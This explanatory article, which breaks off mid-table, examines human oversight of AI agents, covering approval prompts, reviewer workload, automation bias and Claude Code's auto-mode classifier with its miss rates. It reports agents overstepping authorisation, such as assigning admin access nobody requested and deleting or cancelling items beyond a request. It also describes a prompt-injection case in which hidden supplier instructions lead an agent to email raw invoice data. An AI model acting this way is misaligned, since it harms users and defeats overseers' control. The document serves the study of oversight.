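# Human-in-the-loop requirements for autonomous AI agents

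## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must take part in a decision that an automated system could otherwise carry out alone. Laws and company policies contain such rules, and many products enforce one. Increasingly, the system is an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, browsers, payment systems or commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea, which predates AI agents, to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. Someone who clicks "approve" in an agent's window may be doing all three jobs at once, usually while trying to do other work.

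An agent that pays a small firm's bills might open the mailbox, read a supplier's invoice, look for the matching purchase order, enter a bank transfer and file the receipt. The firm's bookkeeper can be involved in this work in four ways.

A person can influence an agent by setting its task. For example, she might tell it to pay every invoice under 2,000 euros that matches an order, give it access to the account, and leave. Her influence then depends on how well she foresaw what would come in. With agents, nobody foresees all of it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list the possible sequences of actions or failures beforehand.

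An agent can fill in each payment and then wait for a person to approve it before any money moves. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI component of a warehouse system decides to reorder goods and a person checks the order before it goes out, changing the quantity or timing if necessary.

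She can watch. The transfers go out on their own, a screen lists them as they go, and a button halts the agent.

Or she can review the agent's work afterwards, say at the end of the month with the bank statement next to her. By then the money has left, but she may get some of it back, and she can change the agent's instructions so that the mistake does not recur. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight. It uses information accumulated over days or weeks to prevent future harm.

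### In the loop, on the loop

A human is in the loop when an action takes effect only after a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden made the same distinction, between approving a system's output and monitoring the system with the option to intervene. Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely, for anyone who gives feedback or labels data, so an organisation can promise a human in the loop in its policy and provide only someone who reads logs once a week.

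In practice, the two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. While the bookkeeper is at lunch, the invoices wait if she has to approve each transfer, but the firm pays them if she is only watching.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, with five roles for the user. As an operator, the bookkeeper makes the payments herself, and the agent helps when asked. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, she gives preferences and directions while the agent plans and does the work. She can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work herself. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs her sign-off. As an observer,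 she has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

"Human in the loop" corresponds poorly to the approver level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, because most of what an agent does at that level never reaches the approver. They assign a low level of autonomy to an agent that must consult its user before every action, however capable it is. So "a human approves" can describe an arrangement near the bottom of the scale or one step from the top, depending on which actions wait for approval. "Human on the loop" is closest to the observer level, though a person who can cancel one transfer without shutting down the whole agent has more power than the observer on this scale.

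Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's position on the scale is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can place the same model, with the same tools, at any of the five levels. They also concede that a higher or lower level need not mean more or less danger. They write that an agent that can earn money entirely alone and one that needs a simple approval from its user to do so pose similar risks. The level also doesn't establish whether the person can accomplish anything in the assigned role. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make a similar point about people who monitor agents, warning against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

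### Conditions for a meaningful intervention

An intervention is meaningful when the person understands the situation and acts early enough, and with enough power, to change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions for effective oversight from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. The person must have causal power over the system or its effects. She must know enough about the situation and her options, a condition called epistemic access. She must have the self-control to decide on a course of action and follow it through. She must also have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to avert the risk.

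For work with agents, it helps to divide these a little differently, into information, understanding, time, authority, willingness, and an action that someone can still stop or reverse. Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice identical to a real supplier's except for the bank account. The agent finds a matching order and prepares the payment.

If the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the bookkeeper cannot spot the fraud, because both are correct. The screen has to show the account number and preferably also that it has changed. Gaube and colleagues separate the availability of a cue from its detection and its interpretation. An account number in small grey type among twenty other fields is available but easy to miss. To interpret the cue, the bookkeeper has to know that a changed account is a common sign of fraud, and it helps to know that the agent matches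 invoices by name and amount. Sterz and colleagues require only that her knowledge be sufficient for the purpose, so a bookkeeper who cannot explain how a language model works may still be the right person for this check.

Authority means that she may reject the payment and has the access rights to do so without a finance director's approval. Together with knowledge and training, this makes her a qualified operator, someone able to judge and overrule the system's decision. European law requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with broadly these qualities. Her willingness to reject a payment is easier to overlook. If her manager counts invoices cleared per hour, each rejection hurts her performance figures, while an approval has no immediate downside for her. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the organisational factors that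 undermine oversight.

The last condition depends more on the overseer's circumstances than on the overseer. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work, or the option to object in a workplace that disregards the overseer's objections by default. A "cancel" button that removes a transfer from the agent's list after the bank has sent the money is also a pseudo-option.

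Gaube and colleagues sort most of this under two headings. Oversight capability covers the person's authority, skills, willingness, grasp of the current situation, and coordination with any other overseers. Intervention feasibility covers whether an action is available at that moment, whether it addresses the risk, how much effort and money it takes, and what side effects it has. Either can be missing without the other. A well-trained bookkeeper who spots fraud ten seconds after an instant payment has cleared is capable of oversight, but intervention is infeasible. If the bank allows recalls for a day but nobody has told her, she lacks oversight capability even though intervention is feasible.

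The distinction matters because training and staffing can improve capability, but they can't slow down an instant payment. That takes a design change, such as a holding period. Feasibility is also a matter of degree. If the only control is a switch that halts every payment in the firm, the bookkeeper will reasonably wait until she is sure something is wrong before using it. Herrmann argues for controls that correct a single case and then let the automatic process resume, because an emergency stop ends the process altogether. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all for systems of many interacting agents.

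Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By this argument, an employer who names someone as overseer but withholds the power to intervene would be wrong to blame that person.

### Two sums to do in advance

Time can go wrong in two ways: one case moves too fast, or too many cases arrive. A simple inequality covers each. For the single case:

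> time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Chemical plant engineers use a version of this rule. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes how to calculate the time available, called the process safety time. It is the gap between the value that sets off the alarm and the value at which the equipment is in danger, divided by the speed at which the value changes. The operator has to "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act" within that time, and the industry guideline the paper follows recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm.

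One of Akintoye and Harrow's examples is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. For an operator to have 20 minutes to respond, the temperature could rise by no more than 2 degrees a minute on average. They simulated this fault, caused by a closed refrigerant valve, and two faults in a distillation column, one in which the pressure rose and one in which the liquid at the bottom drained away. The available time was well below the minimum in each case. They concluded that an alarm that relies on a person to respond could not count as an effective layer of protection against these faults. More generally, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators must have enough time to respond before the condition of the plant escalates.

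The same method works for invoices, though the 20-minute figure does not apply. Suppose the bank releases each transfer 30 minutes after the agent enters it. The bookkeeper checks the list every 15 minutes and needs five minutes to open a suspicious invoice and compare account numbers, one minute to decide and one to cancel. At worst, she cancels the transfer 22 minutes after it was entered, in time to stop the payment. If she checks only once an hour, the worst case is 67 minutes, and she stops the fraud only if she happens to check early enough. If the bank settles payments in seconds, she cannot stop them in time however often she plans to check.

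All of this applies to the bookkeeper who watches payments go out. When she must approve each payment, she is under less time pressure, because the money doesn't move until she clicks. This is the main advantage of being in the loop. The disadvantage is delay. When a reactor is heating up or a car is approaching a pedestrian, delay is itself dangerous, and holding an action back for approval protects nobody.

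The inequality for many cases is:

> requests per hour × minutes per review ≤ staffed minutes per hour

If a company runs 50 agents and each makes 20 tool calls an hour (uses of a file, browser, payment system or similar tool), the agents make 1,000 calls an hour. If one call in ten goes to a person for review, reviewers receive 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, these take 200 minutes, which is full-time work for about 3.3 reviewers.

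"Fully" here means that reviewers take no breaks and requests arrive exactly when somebody is free. Four reviewers would be busy 83% of the time. If requests come at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the standard formula for queues (Erlang's) gives an average wait of about two minutes before anyone opens a request. A fifth reviewer brings the wait below half a minute. For agents that act without approval, this wait belongs on the left-hand side of the first inequality, so a team can miss a deadline because its reviewers are busy, even if each of them works fast enough to meet it.

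Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated how many unmanned aircraft one operator could supervise. Their estimate dropped by up to 67% when they included the time that aircraft spend waiting for the operator. Even in a highly automated set-up, where the operator dealt only with exceptions, it dropped by 36%. The largest part of the waiting came from operators losing track of what was going on, not from aircraft queuing for their attention.

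Each reviewer in the example handles 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes, which is also a fast pace by control-room standards. IChemE (2021), the chemical engineers' institution, cites an international standard under which an average of six alarms an hour is acceptable in normal operation. At that rate, the same 100 requests would need about 17 people. The comparison is rough, since an alarm can call for a long diagnosis and a plant operator has other duties, whereas many approval requests are trivial. Still, the fivefold difference is large enough to raise the question of what reviewers do in their two minutes.

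*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes treating the limit as a hard one. The organisation sets a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracks how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Otherwise, the reviews get shorter without anyone deciding that they should. A single reviewer can clear all 100 requests in an hour by spending 36 seconds on each, which satisfies the inequality again but may make the review worthless.

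The other option is to send people fewer requests. The same framework recommends this too, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. The example already includes some sorting of this kind, because 900 calls an hour never reach a reviewer. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can always tell which of its actions are consequential. The sorting is therefore a safety check in its own right. If it classes a dangerous action as harmless, the reviewers never see it, however good they are.

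A team that satisfies both inequalities will still let some dangerous actions through. The share that gets past a check, human or automatic, is the check's miss rate. For planning purposes, HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care in the design of alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, but no lower. These figures are assumptions for industrial plants, not measurements of people who supervise AI agents, but they give an idea of how reliable safety engineers expect a person to be under good conditions.

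### What supervision does to the supervisor

So far we have assumed that the reviewer always needs two minutes and that her judgment doesn't get worse over time. Psychologists who study automation have good reasons to doubt this.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. People rely on the suggestion instead of looking for information themselves. A bookkeeper who enters payments herself looks up the supplier's account number because she has to type it. When she approves a completed form, the number is already there and looks as if somebody has checked it. Mitchell and colleagues mention a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. An approval request always shows the system's decision first. People who must approve many requests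 that are nearly always harmless also become less attentive, which is called approval fatigue. Sterz and colleagues cite cases of the opposite error, in which people trusted the system too little and overrode correct outputs.

Another reason is the loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is relevant at a given moment. People mostly gain this awareness just by doing a task, but someone who only watches has to make an effort to build it, and it fades when nothing requires it. In the first inequality, the time to understand therefore grows with the time since the person was last involved. Five minutes to review a suspicious invoice may be enough for a bookkeeper who has been following the day's payments, but far too little for one who has just come back from a meeting. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, the drones were kept waiting because their operators had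 lost situation awareness.

The classic account of these problems is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Typically these are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

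Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Yet a takeover happens when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades unless people use it and get feedback. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm does not have that time.

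People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes a decision faster than a person, from more data and by more exact criteria, even an attentive person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear how far to trust a person's judgement of the result if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

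It is still partly an open question how much of this applies to AI agents. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies of control rooms and does not measure how quickly anyone's skill declines. Mitchell and colleagues believe that the irony holds for agents ("oversight degrades the overseer"), but much of their evidence is early, and some is self-reported by developers. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors. Checking a faster or cleverer machine is also less difficult in principle for some tasks than for others. The bookkeeper cannot read forty invoices as fast as the agent, but she can ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

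Most of Bainbridge's remedies cost money. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators if that is impossible. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She thought it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failures artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. The more recent *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends something similar, adding known errors to the stream of requests to measure whether reviewers catch them and to keep reviewers engaged. This differs somewhat from what Bainbridge opposed, because a planted request can test the reviewer without the agent itself failing, and an employer can tell reviewers that such tests occur. But a reviewer who learns that most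 of the errors she finds are fake may assume that the rest are too.

Bainbridge did not think training or practice would help with failures that develop within seconds. She argued that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that the process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

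## Approval prompts in a coding agent, and the automatic check that replaced them

Most measurements of how people handle approval requests come from programming, because software developers adopted AI agents before other professions did. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through the AI company Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands on the developer's computer.

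Until August 2026, Claude Code kept a human in the loop by default. It could read files freely, but before changing a file or running a command, it stopped and asked the user to approve that action through a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which announced the automatic check that later replaced these prompts, describes the default as safe but says it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

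In principle, the prompts largely meet the conditions for a meaningful intervention. The action waits as long as the user likes, and the user can read the proposed command and has the authority to refuse it. Their weakness is that they depend on the user reading and understanding every command, even on the two-hundredth prompt of the day.

### What users did with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. In both, Anthropic attributes the high rate to habit, or approval fatigue.

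The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because careful and careless users would both approve nearly everything. If one prompt in 10,000 concerned a dangerous action, a reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would approve 99.99% of prompts, and someone who answered 100 prompts each working day would see a dangerous one about every five months. Most of the 3% that users do refuse would then probably be harmless actions that they didn't want for some other reason.

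Anthropic's figure for plans is more informative. Claude Code has a mode in which it studies the code and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. Users reject 39% of these plans. This rate doesn't measure the same thing as the rejection rate for commands, because a user who rejects a plan is often asking for a better draft. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the option is labelled "No, keep planning" and that the user can tell the agent what to change. Still, the same people who approve 97% of commands will disagree with the agent when it shows them a readable proposal about something they care about.

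Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in advance. About 5% had approved every shell command. Another 43% had approved any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent, since a program can do nearly everything a command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. And 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts.

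Claude Code asked for approval by default, but in a quarter of sessions almost nobody was asked, and in many others the user had exempted the most powerful commands from approval. Anthropic therefore had to compare its automatic check with what users actually did, which was much less than reviewing every action.

### From approving to interrupting

Users who turn off the prompts may still supervise the agent. The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.

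Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. People who approve each action in advance have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

This is plausible, but not every interruption prevents damage. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the data don't show how many.

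A developer watching the agent, like anyone on the loop, also has limited time to intervene. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A command that deletes files can finish in a second, so a developer who checks every ten minutes will usually find out after it has run.

Data from outside Anthropic also show that users are far from passive. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back against its response after about 46% of their prompts. Because users push back only after the agent has responded, this works well for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but not for a deleted database.

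Human oversight also seems to decline as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic concluded from these findings that a legal requirement for people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the product that such a rule would slow down. But researchers can test how often people catch a dangerous action in an approval prompt.

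### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also tested its automatic check, a classifier, on the same commands.

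The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, the other two cells of the table are 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
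| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company could run both checks and stop any command that either one rejects. Using both would have caught 943 commands here, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person would have had to answer every prompt in all 1,053 sessions to catch those six extra commands.

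Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The difference is probably too large to be chance, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people as well. If so, multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how many dangerous actions get past both.

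Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when theirs arrived may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

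Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers who were still fresh missed 83% of the dangerous commands. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the command would do, in which case a screen explaining its effects might have helped, or perhaps they never expected a prompt to matter. The testers failed almost nine times in ten. Britain's safety regulator assumes that plant operators fail one time in ten, though the testers had been hired to do a coding task, not to watch for alarms.

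### How the classifier decides

The classifier is a language model that runs separately from the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's name for the new arrangement, actions that can't change anything run immediately, as do some routine actions that are easy to review and undo. The classifier checks every other action before it runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier then compares the proposed action with more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. It checks a short list of exceptions and finally judges whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent decided to do on its own initiative counts as unauthorised.

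Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the command because the user hadn't asked for administrator access, though the command would have been acceptable if they had.

To save time and money, the classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and may reverse it. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present.

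The classifier is therefore a safety module in the sense that it is a separate component that can block the agent, but people who want safety modules before any agent runs unsupervised may mean something more reliable.

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March 2026. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude, trying to be helpful, had attempted something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak confidential data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees.

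In the same data, the first stage alone had a miss rate of 6.6% on the 52 real cases and a false alarm rate of 8.5%. Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

Anthropic's engineers found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. They tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A human reviewer ought to be better at avoiding this mistake, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to infer it.

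### A million actions

The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If agents took a million actions and one in 10,000 were dangerous, a share chosen for easy arithmetic, there would be 100 dangerous actions and 999,900 harmless ones.

At the March rates, the classifier blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 4,000, so only one in 49 blocked actions is dangerous. Because the base rate of dangerous actions is so low, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous.

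| Check | Dangerous actions missed, of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, first stage only | 7 | 85,000 |
| Classifier, both stages | 17 | 4,000 |
| Person, at the testers' average | 86 | unknown |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 95 | unknown |

The rows come from different datasets, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. The figure of 17 misses per 100 is based on nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's employees, whose work may differ from other users' work. The human figures come from commands that Anthropic selected for the August study, and the classifier missed 11% on those commands.

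Even so, the example helps explain why the false alarms are tolerable. If all 4,000 interrupted users, they would bring back some of the fatigue auto mode was meant to prevent. Instead, the agent usually tries another route, and the user isn't told. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block.

A thorough human check would also find few dangerous actions for the time it took. At two minutes per action, reviewing all one million actions would take about 33,000 hours, or 333 hours for each dangerous action. Reviewing only the 4,083 blocked actions would take 136 hours, but it would find none of the 17 dangerous actions that the classifier missed, because those are among the about 996,000 actions it allowed.

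### How much weight the comparison can bear

Anthropic built the classifier, chose the dangerous commands, commissioned the comparison and published the result. It also benefits when customers leave the agent running. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, users of the mode submit about 25% more finished code changes.

The testers had no code of their own to protect. A developer whose own work is at risk may read prompts more carefully, so the study could understate what real users catch. It could also overstate it, because the testers knew they were being evaluated. Still, real users would have to be about six and a half times as good as the testers to match the classifier. The 97% approval rate is not evidence that they are that much more careful, though it doesn't rule it out.

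More seriously, Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the study. A check that refused everything would catch all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that the classifier is nothing like that, but it describes an earlier version, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

The study also measures typical reviewers, which is the right comparison for choosing a default but not for every user. In March, Anthropic's engineers conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it can't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

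Data from real use are consistent with the study, though they also have weaknesses. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, about as severe as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The auto mode percentage would also be lower, without auto mode being any safer, if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons.

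Two outside firms also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, which cut its miss rate across all the attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement did not come only from patching known cases.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models rather than the permission checks, since the average success rate was only 0.09% with the checks switched off. The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe the result but asked for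 more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, after testing auto mode in April without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. In each case the user's general wish was clear, but the request could leave some doubt about which items the user meant. The right items sat next to very similar ones that belonged to somebody else or were still in use. A fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

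Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The rate was this high partly because auto mode treated 93 of the 253 actions as routine and never sent them to the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did see, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no check.

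Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They built their tasks around the boundary of what the user had authorised, where mistakes are most likely, while Anthropic collected accidents from everyday work. Their false alarm rate also shows how unusual the tasks are, because hardly anyone could work with auto mode if it blocked a third of permitted actions in ordinary use.

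The test covered one model and four kinds of artificial task. Each request ran once, and another Claude model judged the actions. A human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. The disputed verdicts make little difference to the total, but the test is eight months old, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment it protects.

Even with these caveats, the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of work the agent is doing. Within the stress test alone, it ranged from 53.1% for cancelling jobs to 92.9% for deleting outdated files. More exact requests did not reliably help. Auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when it covered a wide range of items, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Vaguer wording made no clear difference. Ji and colleagues did not test people on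 the same tasks. Human reviewers might do better here than in the August study, because the person who typed the request would know which files they meant. The prompt would still have to show them whose files the agent was about to delete.

### What is left for people to review

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

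Following this advice requires deciding beforehand which operations are sensitive. Claude Code lets users and administrators write rules that force a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode, or forbid them in every mode. A team can require approval for every command that changes its customer database and leave the rest to the classifier. The classifier also blocks the release of new software to live systems by default.

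A developer who sees three prompts a week will tire of them less than one who sees a hundred a day. But the August study gives little reason to think that showing fewer prompts is enough, since testers still missed 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. The review that Anthropic recommends would have to be more like how users treat plans. Reviewers would need to read a description of the whole change, with enough time and context to disagree with it.

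Approval prompts are disappearing as a default. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of a restricted workspace, where Codex would otherwise have asked the user. Claude Code's auto mode became generally available in July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. By early December, it was the standard starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on all plans, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

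In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same individual and team plans. It said it had used the findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data are specific to Claude Code. A miss rate for shell commands is weak evidence of how often the check would overlook a changed bank account on an invoice.

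## Experiments on what a reviewer needs to see

The testers in Anthropic's August study may have approved dangerous commands because they weren't paying attention, or because a line of shell code gave them too little information. Developers can fix a lack of information with a better screen, but that will do little for inattention, which employers will have to address by changing how reviewers work or relying on them less. One way to find out which problem it is is to keep the decision the same and change only what the screen shows.

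Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, ran such an experiment with 80 volunteers. They focused mainly on requests that look harmless on an ordinary approval prompt because the agent is allowed to take each step, even though the steps together break a rule.

### A forbidden email made of permitted steps

In their example, an agent has to check a company's invoices and email a report to an outside auditor, and the user has told it to include "summary totals only". While reading the files, the agent finds instructions that an attacker has hidden in a supplier's note. It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor.

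On an ordinary prompt, the user sees a short description of the email. They asked the agent to send the auditor a report, so unless they open the file, even a careful reader has no reason to refuse. A second screen adds exact details, such as the file name and the recipient, but these are correct too.

A third screen adds the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent has done. One entry records that the agent selected raw rows. A reader can now work out what is wrong, but only by connecting that entry to the later one where the agent wrote the file, and then to the email.

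The fourth screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes this connection for the reader. It shows the original instruction at the top. The text just above the approve and deny buttons reads, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and explains that the email would send this file to the auditor. The reader can open the log entries that support this text. The screen doesn't label the email as a violation, so the reader still has to compare it with the rule.

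Twenty people used each screen. Each of them judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, which makes 960 decisions in all.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
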